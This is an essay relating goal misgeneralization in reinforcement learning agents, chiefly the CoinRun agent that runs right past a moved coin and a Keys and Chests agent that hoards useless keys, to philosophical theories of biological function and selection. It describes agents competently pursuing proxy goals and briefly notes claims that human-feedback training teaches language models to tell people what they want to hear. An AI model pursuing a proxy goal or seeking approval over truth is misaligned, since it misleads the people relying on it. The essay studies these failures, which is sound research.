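# Goal misgeneralization as a gap between selected function and current disposition

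## Goal misgeneralization, functions and dispositions

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system meets a situation unlike those in its training and remains skilful but pursues something other than the goal its designers trained it on. Researchers have discussed the worry since at least 2016 and settled on the name in 2022. In an older, similar debate, philosophers of biology ask what makes pumping blood the purpose of a heart, and whether an organ keeps its purpose when it no longer does its job. The same question applies to an AI system that has failed in this way. It is unclear whether the system is still *for* what it learned to do in training, and what anyone would gain by saying that it is.

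### The CoinRun experiment

The usual example of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game like Sonic but much simpler. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether a program that had learned on some levels could play others. Software builds each level from a number called a seed, which gives a practically unlimited supply of new levels for this test. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

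Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game for the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. They trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using only the pixels on the screen as input. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent (a program that acts in an environment) learned to get there reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and ran the same agent without further training.

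The agent ran to the right-hand end of the level, still getting past the enemies and obstacles but usually missing the coin. Langosco and colleagues write that it "generally ignores the coin completely", which slightly overstates their results. An agent running through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they worked out how often that would happen to an agent that couldn't see the coin. The real agent collected the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin's position had a small influence on where it went.

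The CoinRun agent was rewarded for the right thing, getting the coin, in both training and the test, but it scored badly in the test. This differs from specification gaming, the better-known route to an unintended goal, in which designers mistakenly write a reward that a system can collect without doing what they wanted, and the system scores well by doing so.

The agent had not lost its skill either. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In the slides for their conference talk, they illustrate a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the image that the network receives. An agent with altered input and an agent that runs past the coin may both finish with no points, but the second has kept nearly everything it learned about jumping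 and dodging.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner pair of cases because both failures happen to one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes between episodes. During training it shares the world with an expert bot that visits the spheres correctly, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. When they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent gets past all the obstacles and follows the anti-expert around the course, collecting a penalty for each wrong sphere. The agent's past reward is part of its input, so it always has information that something is wrong.

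An agent that stands still or moves at random in that world usually scores 0 or 1, while one that follows the anti-expert gets a large negative score. Safety researchers consider the distinction between incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal important mostly because a competent system with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach states that an incompetent one would be unlikely to reach by accident.

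### How the agent came to run right

CoinRun agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Here the reward is 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. A policy is the rule that determines the next move from what is on the screen. In this experiment the network implements the policy, and its weights, the network's adjustable numbers, determine which policy it implements.

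Gradient descent sets the network's weights. For each weight, a computer works out whether a slight increase or decrease would improve performance on the latest batch of play. It then shifts every weight a little in its better direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. In CoinRun, this makes moves that tended to lead to a coin more probable on similar screens, but it gives the network no information about what the points were for.

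The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets during training, together with how often each one occurs. In CoinRun's training distribution, the obstacles varied widely but the coin's location never varied. Moving the coin after training is a distribution shift, a change between the situations in training and those that come later.

In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" called for the same behavior and earned the same points, so reward gave no reason to prefer either rule. The right-hand end of the level was a proxy, a feature that coincided with the rewarded outcome in training but need not coincide with it elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals cannot be distinguished by behavior during training but can be elsewhere.

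Something other than the reward must determine which rule the network learns. This is partly inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or "denser", meaning that the learner can make progress on them more often. Running right is plausibly both, because it requires no coin detector and the agent can do it at every step of a level, whereas it can get the coin only once, at the end.

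Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in this game. But this remedy requires somebody to know which feature to vary, so later work has looked for methods that need less foresight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for high average reward with training for low worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the best reward it could have got. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately achieves the first aim, but cannot occur under the second. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization better than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that the theorem describes.

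### What a heart is for

Langosco and colleagues use evolution to explain how a learner can end up with a proxy. Natural selection favored traits that left more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about maximizing the number of their children. The paper doesn't develop the comparison further. Philosophers of biology have worked on a related problem for half a century, and their first example is usually the heart.

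A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to the etiological theory ("etiology" means causal history), this is because the pumping of ancestral hearts kept animals alive long enough to reproduce, which helps explain why hearts exist now. The thumping contributed nothing to the animals' survival or reproduction, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) points out. An item's etiological function, or selected function, is what past items of its kind did that explains why such items still exist.

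The philosopher Larry Wright gave an early and very general version of the theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) summarizes it as saying that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others later explained the "because" in terms of natural selection. Both versions distinguish functions from lucky benefits. Holding up glasses is not a function of noses, because it is no part of why people have them.

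1000-Word Philosophy raises the objection that my heart is supposed to pump my blood, which no ancestor's heart ever did. On Neander's definition, though, a heart's function is to do what items of its *type* did that led to their selection, and those hearts pumped the blood of whatever animal they were in. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that a present purpose cannot consist in past events. The objection matters for AI because, on this theory, a system's function also lies in its training and not in anything it is doing today.

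A disposition is what a thing would do in a given situation, given its current make-up. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to happen. One well-known counterexample is a glass in thick packing material, which would survive a blow but still seems fragile. The problem is milder for a network with fixed weights, because a researcher can learn how it responds to a given screen by showing it that screen, although nobody can test every screen it might be shown.

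Something can have a function without being disposed to perform it. The pineal gland, in the brain, has the function of secreting melatonin. Suppose that internal damage leaves one person's gland unable to secrete any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the etiological theory allows the gland to keep its function while lacking the disposition to perform it, so the theory can count the gland as malfunctioning. By contrast, Robert Cummins holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, and that a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function of circulating it.

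### Two questions about the agent that missed the coin

The CoinRun agent is only loosely comparable to the damaged gland. Its weights are as they are because they led to coins, so it can be described as having the function of getting coins but the disposition to run right. But damage changed the gland, whereas the network's weights, and so its responses to every possible screen, were the same in the last training level and the first test level. Running right earned the points in training and stopped earning them when the researchers rearranged the level. The agent is therefore closer to a healthy lung under water than to a diseased one.

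One question is whether CoinRun is best described as a case in which the agent's function persists but the disposition that used to serve it no longer does. The other is whether knowing the agent's function would have let anyone predict, before the coin moved, what the agent would do. Someone who knew only that its function was to get coins would presumably have predicted, wrongly, that it would go to the coin.

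A more detailed training history can help predict an agent's behavior. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put maze-running agents through more than 100 different training sequences and tested them in over 250 new environments. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent with one another, and a simple model of the training sequence predicted these choices with good accuracy. It is a separate question whether knowing the training sequence amounts to knowing the agent's *function*, a word Brown and Young do not use in the philosophers' sense.

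Few writers have addressed either question directly. Langosco and colleagues do not use a theory of function. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) extends the etiological theory to trained networks but does not discuss goal misgeneralization. Four views are still available, most of them drawn from arguments about other topics.

On the etiological view, applying Butlin's account to this case, the agent's features have the function of producing whatever effect led training to preserve them, and they keep that function after the coin has moved. Shah and colleagues look at present behavior instead. They ascribe to a system whatever goal its actions can be seen as achieving, and they don't require the system to represent that goal internally. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system has a "deployment function" to do something if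 people design, deploy or use it to do that, whatever its training task was. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) takes the most deflationary view, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not express how good an outcome is. Training would then shape the agent without setting a standard for it to meet. Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy from reward without building a model of the environment. These methods include PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agent.

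## How training could give a model a function

The etiological reading of CoinRun, which credits the agent with the function of getting coins, assumes that a history of adjustment can confer functions, as a history of natural selection can. Nobody has to defend that assumption for hearts, which have functions because some ancestral hearts kept their owners alive better than others did. The CoinRun agent, however, is a single network with no ancestors, whose weights an algorithm adjusted many thousands of times.

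### Which histories confer functions

Under Wright's 1973 theory, the network would have a function, since its weights are there because they led to coins. But the theory assigns functions to too many things. Butlin repeats a counterexample that Christopher Boorse published in 1976, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so by Wright's test the leak has the function of releasing gas. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so passing the same test is weak support for the claim that the network has a function.

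Wright's successors mostly kept his idea but narrowed the kind of history that can give something a function. Millikan requires functional items to belong to "reproductively established families", which means roughly that later members are copies of earlier ones. Neander, writing with Alex Rosenberg, ties functions to lineages of traits under selection. A leak does not reproduce, so both proposals exclude it. Millikan's proposal still allows learned behaviors to have functions, because she thinks that an animal's repeating a behavior after it succeeds is a kind of reproduction.

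In 2018 Nicholas Shea gave up looking for a single rule and instead listed the processes that can give a feature a function. They are natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the survival of an individual organism, the last of which doesn't matter for networks. When one of these processes makes a feature persist because of its effects, Shea calls the feature stabilized, and its function is to produce those effects. As Butlin reports it, Shea defends the list against the charge of being ad hoc by arguing that selection and learning both build complex systems in nature, and both enable organisms to bring about outcomes robustly, that is, across varied circumstances. Nothing similar is true of the leak. Butlin adds that every real learning process comes from natural selection or from a designer. Learning therefore has a function of its own, which makes it less surprising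 that its products have functions too.

Stabilization can also single out one effect from several that occur together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses Shea's example of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. The frog has this disposition because such things have tended to be flies, or at any rate food, so catching a fly counts as success and catching some other small black object does not. In CoinRun's training levels, the wall and the coin appeared together just as reliably, but only the coin produced points.

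### Butlin's account of functions and goals

Butlin adopts Shea's idea and identifies five elements that selection and learning have in common. The table shows how these elements apply to natural selection and to the CoinRun agent.

| Element | Natural selection | Training the CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features last or change | A population and its traits | The network and its weights |
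| An environment | The habitat | The game's levels |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions each generation meets | The pixels on the screen |
| Outputs that affect the environment | What the organisms do | The character's moves |
| Feedback that settles which features last | Number of offspring | Points, and the next screen |

Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, since selection changes a population over generations and learning changes a single system. In both, though, features become stable because something in the environment is stable, as the coin's position was in CoinRun.

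A feature's effects bring feedback, which determines whether the feature stays. So a stabilized feature is there partly because of what earlier instances of it did. This is the kind of explanation that gives a heart its function, and Butlin concludes that a stabilized feature has the function of producing whatever effect caused it to be stabilized.

Strictly speaking, functions belong to features of the network, such as a combination of weights or a tendency to jump when a certain sight appears. Butlin uses "goal" only for whole systems and applies a more demanding standard to it, which he explains by comparing two well-known networks.

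AlexNet, from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. The network gave a probability to each category, and the algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the weights. DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score, without being given the right moves. Unlike AlexNet's answers, DQN's moves affected which inputs came next, and a move that earned nothing could be the only way to reach a large reward later.

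DQN copes with this by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts the estimate in the direction of an error term:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward DQN has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest current estimate there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one move earns nothing but leads to a situation where a second move earns 10 points. The estimate for the second move rises first. Once it reaches 10, the formula pulls the estimate for the first move toward 9 if γ is 0.9. Credit passes back along the sequence in this way, so DQN may learn to choose the first move over one that gives a small reward immediately.

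Butlin calls this kind of behavior instrumental, because the system produces an output because of what that output makes possible later. AlexNet's training could not produce such behavior. Both networks have features with functions, but only DQN has a goal, because only its training used information about what followed the network's outputs to make greater reward over a whole episode more likely.

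The CoinRun agent learned by PPO, which Butlin does not discuss, but it should belong in the same category as DQN. Butlin counts even Monte Carlo control as the right sort of learning. This very simple method averages the total reward that followed each action and keeps no record of where the action led. PPO also credits actions with rewards that come later. Langosco and colleagues had stopped training the agent before they moved the coin, but on Butlin's view a frozen system keeps its status because it still acts as a result of the right sort of learning.

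It follows that the agent had the goal of collecting reward, which in this game means coins, even while it was running past one. By "goal" Butlin means a standard for the activity of a whole system, set by the system's history rather than by an observer. He says explicitly that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to behave in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. When safety researchers say that the agent pursued the wrong goal, they are describing how it behaved, and Butlin's account would supply the standard by which that behavior was wrong.

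### Whether gradient descent selects anything

All this assumes that learning resembles selection closely enough to confer functions, an assumption Justine Kingsbury challenged in 2008. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, quote her demand that anyone who calls a process selection must specify "what it is, in that process, that reproduces and forms a lineage". When a person weighs two hypotheses and keeps one, the surviving hypothesis outlasts its rival but doesn't reproduce. Kingsbury regards that as sorting, which confers no functions. Waves, for example, sort the rocks on a beach by grinding down the soft ones, but nobody thinks the hardness of the remaining rocks has a function.

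Gradient descent looks less like selection than the case of the two hypotheses does, since it doesn't have two candidates to choose between. Each step overwrites the old weights with slightly different ones. The algorithm makes no copies and discards no competitors, and the new weights replace the old ones before they have had any effect.

Garson and Papineau reply that the demand for copying is arbitrary. They propose that a trait's function is the effect that contributed in the past to its differential reproduction *or* its differential persistence, meaning that the trait lasted better than others in the same population. They illustrate this with a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of the rat's neurons responds to red and another to blue, and each has a synapse, or connection, onto a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat tries to eat both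 kinds of thing and gets food only from the red ones. If its brain keeps the red neuron's synapse and eliminates the blue neuron's as a result, the red neuron's synapse has acquired the function of causing feeding.

They could have answered Kingsbury by describing later synapses as offspring of the successful one, but they think this stretches the idea of copying too far. If a woman has a second child because her first brought her so much joy, that doesn't make the second a copy of the first.

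Their reply supports the claim that the network has a function, though less than it first appears to. It no longer requires copying, but it still requires a population whose members compete, as the rat's two synapses do. It is not obvious what would compete inside a single network. For the CoinRun agent, the best candidates are its possible actions. During training the agent chose its moves partly at random, so on similar screens it sometimes jumped and sometimes did not. Training made the moves that preceded reward more probable, and because the probabilities have to sum to one, other moves became less probable. This is close to the rat's case. AlexNet's training did not sample alternative answers in this way, so the argument is weaker for supervised learning.

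In its simplest form, gradient descent replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and η sets the size of the step. A weight stops moving when its slope is close to zero, so that a small change in either direction would bring no improvement. A settled weight therefore stays where it is because of its effects, as Shea's word "stabilized" suggests. However, the alternatives it was selected over are mostly nearby values that the algorithm never tried.

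Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say the main disanalogy between evolution and training is that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction of lower error. They judge that this makes no difference to functions, because in both cases an optimization process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter, since a breeder who could choose her animals' mutations would still produce traits that are for something. But they do not discuss copying or competition, and optimization alone is too weak a condition for having a function, since a ball that rolls into a hollow minimizes its height without having the function of doing so.

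So training can give a network functions of its own under some versions of the etiological theory but not others. If functions require copying, any function a trained network has must come from somewhere else, such as the people who built it. If Shea's list is right, the network has functions because it learned from feedback. Garson and Papineau's version supports assigning functions to a reinforcement learner's behavior, and less clearly to its individual weights. It is hard to justify requiring copying except as a way to exclude cases like the leak, which Shea's list excludes without that requirement.

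### Identical behavior, different functions

Garson and Papineau hold that a trait's function depends entirely on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends entirely on its present structure. On their view, two things can be exactly alike now but have different functions, which many people find hard to accept.

Butlin discusses a case that an engineer could build by recording what a reinforcement learner does in each situation and using supervised learning to train a second network to give the same outputs. If the imitation is perfect, the two networks have the same dispositions, but Butlin still holds that the first is an agent and the second, which he calls a "mimic", is not. The reinforcement learner's training depended on the results of its actions, whereas the mimic's depended only on whether each output matched the recorded one. The value of the actions affected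 the mimic's training only indirectly, through the source of the data.

A perfect mimic of the CoinRun agent would also run past a coin that someone had moved, so an observer could not tell the two networks apart by watching them play. On the etiological reading, however, only the original would be failing to do what its features are for. The mimic's features have the function of reproducing the original's moves, and they would be doing that.

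Philosophers have an older and much less realistic version of this problem. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Donald Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman, a creature that forms through a quantum accident and is identical to a human, molecule for molecule. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the etiological theory his heart has no function. If the content of thoughts also depends on selected functions, his thoughts are about nothing. Many people take this as a reason to reject the theory.

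Butlin accepts the result and says that a newly formed Swampman would not yet be an agent. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* summarizes a different answer from David Papineau. He thinks that a theory of function, like the scientific identity "water is H2O", only has to fit the actual world. Swampman therefore does not refute the theory, just as an imaginary liquid that behaves like water does not refute the identity. The essay also describes an alternative, which counts something as optimized if its present structure is best explained by supposing that it serves a purpose, whether or not anything ever optimized it. On this view Swampman's thoughts have meaning, but so does "1+1=2" when drifting gas particles happen to spell it.

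Papineau's answer works less well for neural networks, because the mimic requires no miracle. A defender of the theory can still say that the verdict about the mimic is correct. We already distinguish a student who has learned to solve equations from one who has learned to reproduce the first student's answers, even when their answers are identical. The comparison is imperfect, since the two students would normally answer a new problem differently, while a perfect mimic would always match the network it mimics.

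The philosopher Cao argues in an abstract for a talk that dependence on history conflicts with intuitions about Swampman and also fits poorly with psychology and neuroscience, where researchers freely attribute representations to the systems they study. A researcher who wants to know how a brain works now doesn't usually start by establishing how it got that way. The history is at least easier to obtain for trained networks, because developers choose the training data and feedback and can keep records of both.

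### Training history as a standard for language models

Philosophers have recently applied the premise to large language models, usually to find out whether such models can represent anything beyond text. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of writing. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores are the language model's reward.

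In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that models trained with RLHF in particular have the causal history that meaning requires. Williams develops a similar argument with an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people have heard, and nobody retrains the model. When asked for the capital, the model answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to tell people the truth, but succeeded if its task is to give the most likely continuation, because most people would still write "Warsaw". The model's answer and weights are the same either way, so they don't determine which task it has.

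Williams uses a model's training history to decide whether an output is a success or a failure. Pretraining rewards likely continuations. These are often true, but a likely falsehood would be rewarded equally, so truth has no separate influence on the weights. In RLHF, human judges rate responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so whether an answer's meaning is appropriate helps determine which dispositions last. On this account, "Warsaw" is a success for a model that has only been pretrained but can be a failure for one that has also gone through RLHF.

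This affects how researchers should score experiments. Williams discusses a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues found directions in two models' internal activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When the researchers pushed the activity away from a city's true coordinates, the models got worse at naming its country. Both models had only been pretrained, so Williams argues that the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true.

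The inference from RLHF to truth is weaker than Williams suggests. The reward comes from a network that predicts what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a plausible mistake. In setting out the grounds for skepticism, Goldstein and Levinstein describe the second stage of training as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear. If that description is right, RLHF stabilizes a model's tendency to win approval, and truth matters only as far as the judges can recognize it and care about it.

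Researchers also disagree about pretraining. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to see how predicting missing words could give a model functions that involve the outside world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to skeptics that tracking the world may be a good way to predict words, as when a grasp of physics helps with a physics textbook. Training on prediction could therefore select for tracking the world. Williams allows for this possibility and suggests a test. The city that people mention most often with a country is not always its capital, as with Sydney and Australia or Lagos and Nigeria. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the common pairings, and see which adjustment improved its predictions more.

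Goldstein and Levinstein's reply complicates the case of the CoinRun agent. If training can give functions to the means by which a system earns its reward, then a feature that moved the agent to the right may have had the function of moving it right as well as that of getting it to the coin. After the researchers moved the coin, the feature still performed the first function but no longer reliably performed the second.

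## The view that the function persists and the behavior departs from it

Suppose that training did give the CoinRun agent's features the function of getting it to coins. A short argument then shows that they kept this function while the agent was running past one. Butlin supplies the first premise, and the rest mostly concerns when training happens:

1. The function of a feature that training has stabilized is the effect that caused training to stabilize it.
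2. What caused training to stabilize the feature is a fact about the past, and a later change in the environment cannot alter it.
3. So the feature keeps its function when the environment changes.
4. Training stabilized the feature because operating as it does tended to produce that effect in the training environment. Whether it produces the effect elsewhere depends on what the other environment is like.
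5. So in a new environment a feature can have the same function and the same disposition as before, although acting on the disposition no longer serves the function.

On this view, running right was only ever a means of getting coins, and it stopped being a good one when the coin moved.

Someone who accepts the first premise will find the conclusion hard to avoid. A critic can deny that training confers functions at all, or can grant that it does and dispute which effect mattered. The second premise assumes that training is over. If Langosco and colleagues had resumed training with the coin in random places, the weights would have changed, and any that stayed the same would have done so partly for new reasons.

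### Where training enters the weights

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate which way to shift the weights. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives the most common form of this estimate as:

ĝ = Êₜ[∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) Âₜ]

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, which in CoinRun is the picture on the screen, and aₜ is the move the agent made. πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to that move. The gradient ∇θ of its logarithm is the direction in which to shift the weights to make the move more probable. Âₜ, the estimated advantage, is roughly how much better the result of the move was than the agent's expected result in that situation. Êₜ is an average over a finite batch of moves that the agent made. The algorithm shifts the weights a little in the direction ĝ, collects more moves and repeats. PPO also limits how much a batch can change the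 policy.

A toy case with a single weight, θ, shows the effect. The agent jumps at a certain gap with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so the agent jumps half the time. The batch contains one jump with an advantage of +4 and one failure to jump with an advantage of −4. The gradient of the log probability is +0.5 for the jump and −0.5 for the failure to jump, so each contributes +2 and the average is +2. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.2, which raises the probability of jumping from 50% to about 55%.

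The average includes only terms from the batch. Langosco and colleagues used minibatches of 2,048 time steps, and in their main experiment every step came from a level with the coin at the right-hand end. A level with the coin in the middle could have affected the weights only by adding terms to the average, and training included no such levels. The researchers later tested the agent on levels like that but made no updates, so those tests did not affect the weights.

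### Separating the coin from the wall

Running right had several effects that always occurred together in training, such as bringing the character to the coin and to the wall beside it. The argument is incomplete without a reason to say that training kept the behavior because it led to the coin rather than the wall.

Philosophers usually handle such cases with Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* a property and selection *for* it. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, retells Sober's example of a toy cylinder divided by layers with holes in them. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. These balls all happen to be red, so the toy selects red balls as well as small ones, but it selects *for* smallness alone because color doesn't affect which balls fit through the holes. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's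 Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says that there is selection for a biological trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, while selection of a trait requires only that the organisms with it are fitter on average, for whatever reason.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reads Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini as denying that there can be natural selection for one trait and not another when the two always occur together. If they were right, it might seem equally impossible to say whether training selected for reaching the coin or reaching the wall. Sober replies that selection for a trait is a causal relation like any other, and that people often separate a cause from what regularly accompanies it. To find out whether whiskey or ice makes you tipsy, you can drink the whiskey neat and then try ice water. Similarly, when two genes always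 occur together, geneticists can knock out one and then the other.

It is easier to tell what was selected for in CoinRun than in a wild population. Fodor accepted that a sorting toy selects for one property and not another, because the toy's structure determines what can pass through it. CoinRun also has a known mechanism, a reward rule that gives reward only for getting the coin.

If the training were repeated with the wall in place but no coin, an agent that ran right would reach the wall and earn no points. Nothing would then lead training to keep favoring running right. If the coin stayed where it was and the wall were removed, running right would still earn 10 points. Training therefore kept running right because it led to coins, and reaching the wall was only a side effect.

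Langosco and colleagues did not run either version, but the reward rule implies what the results would be. The closest they came was placing a few coins at random during training. This brought an improvement that would be hard to explain if the agent had been rewarded for reaching the end.

PPO complicates this slightly because it trains two parts of the network together. The "actor" chooses moves, the "critic" predicts future reward, and the advantage in the formula depends partly on the critic's predictions. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So during training, a move toward the wall could have received a higher estimated advantage because of the wall. But the critic had learned its predictions from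 rewards that came from coins. If the coins had disappeared, further training would have lowered those predictions, and the wall would have lost its influence on the advantage.

Unlike the imagined experiments, the critic experiment intervenes on a finished network. Changing the training shows what a disposition was kept for, while changing the input to a trained network shows what the disposition is. Removing the coin has a decisive effect in training and almost none on the trained network. In another test of the finished network, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before it. The actor had learned to move right, which the paper calls a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

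An agent can have the function of reaching coins without having any way of tracking them. Some philosophers argue that the frog's detector for small black things represents flies because, if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. Artiga accepts Sober's distinction but argues that it does not support this inference. The parallel inference fails in CoinRun. If the coin had been placed randomly during training, the result would probably have been an agent that pursued coins, but it would have been a different agent. Langosco and colleagues never trained their agent on a level where tracking the coin earned more reward than running right.

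Training that puts some pressure on an agent to track the rewarded object may still not teach it to do so. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. Heading for the corner was therefore an imperfect strategy, and agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

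### Keys that open no chests

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, Keys and Chests, involves a proxy that helped the agent earn reward, unlike the wall in CoinRun. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

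Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. Every key can open a chest, so an agent that collects all three and keeps running into chests will earn as much as the maze allows. Now suppose a test maze has six keys and three chests, so three of the keys are worth nothing. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The delay mattered because, in their training setup, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.1%, so a chest opened 100 steps later counted for about 10% less. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which appeared in a corner of the screen, while chests remained closed.

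The test that separated the coin from the wall works here too. If the training mazes had contained keys but no chests, collecting keys would have earned nothing. If the agent had started each maze with plenty of keys, it could have earned the full reward without collecting any. Training therefore kept key-gathering because it let the agent open chests, which is its function on the etiological view.

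In the test mazes, though, the first few keys still opened chests as they had in training, and only the surplus keys were useless. Key-gathering therefore served its function early in an episode and failed to serve it later, without any change in the network. This fits the persistence argument well, since on that argument a behavior's usefulness depends on the environment but its function does not.

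### The taste for sugar

Biologists have had a similar dispute about human behavior. In 1987 Austin Hughes wrote that it was methodologically weak to explain what people do now by the advantages their ancestors gained from it. Hughes thought that if biology could explain a widespread behavior, it should do so by the behavior's contribution to reproduction today. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, reply that this gets the order of causes wrong. Past selection produced the design of present organisms, and current selection can shape only future ones. A trait is still useful because the present still resembles the past in the relevant ways.

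Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as their example. They think humans have a mechanism that treats closeness in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and later dampens sexual interest. For most of human history, children who grew up together were often relatives, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups and showed little sexual interest in one another as adults, even though there was no inbreeding to prevent. Tooby and Cosmides argue that explaining this avoidance doesn't depend on whether it helped or harmed anyone's reproduction. They write that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Their later slogan was that organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers.

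The kibbutz case closely matches CoinRun. In each, a cue (a shared childhood, the end of the level) stopped accompanying something important that it had reliably accompanied before, and the old response continued. Tooby and Cosmides describe the environment to which a trait is adapted, their counterpart to the training distribution, as a statistical composite of past conditions, weighted by how often they occurred and by their consequences for fitness. The policy-gradient formula has a similar double weighting, since common situations contribute more terms to the average and moves with a large advantage, positive or negative, contribute larger terms.

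The better-known example is the taste for sugar. When sugar was scarce, this taste led people to calories they needed. Where sugar is cheap, the same taste leads many people to eat more than is good for them. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, says that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive now. By "adaptation" he means a trait that natural selection designed for a specific function, so his claim is very nearly that the function persists. The case resembles Keys and Chests more than CoinRun, because sugar still supplies energy and the harm comes from eating too much of it.

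Symons also regards new environments as natural experiments. He suggests that fast food may reveal more about the adaptations behind human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does. Moving the coin was informative in the same way, because two rules that had produced the same behavior in training now produced different behavior.

These precedents show that biologists already distinguish what a trait was selected for from what it does now, and find it useful to do so. They do not independently support the first premise of the persistence argument, because both papers assume that function comes from past selection. Biologists also have to infer a trait's selection history, often from how precisely the trait fits some ancient problem, whereas the reward rule and training levels for CoinRun are on record.

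### Coins or reward

The result of the persistence argument depends on how the function is described. If the function of running right was to reach the right-hand end of the level, the agent still performed it after the coin moved, and there was no gap between function and behavior. If the function was to raise reward, there is still a gap, but in different cases. A defender of the argument therefore needs a reason to prefer "reach the coin" other than wanting there to be a gap.

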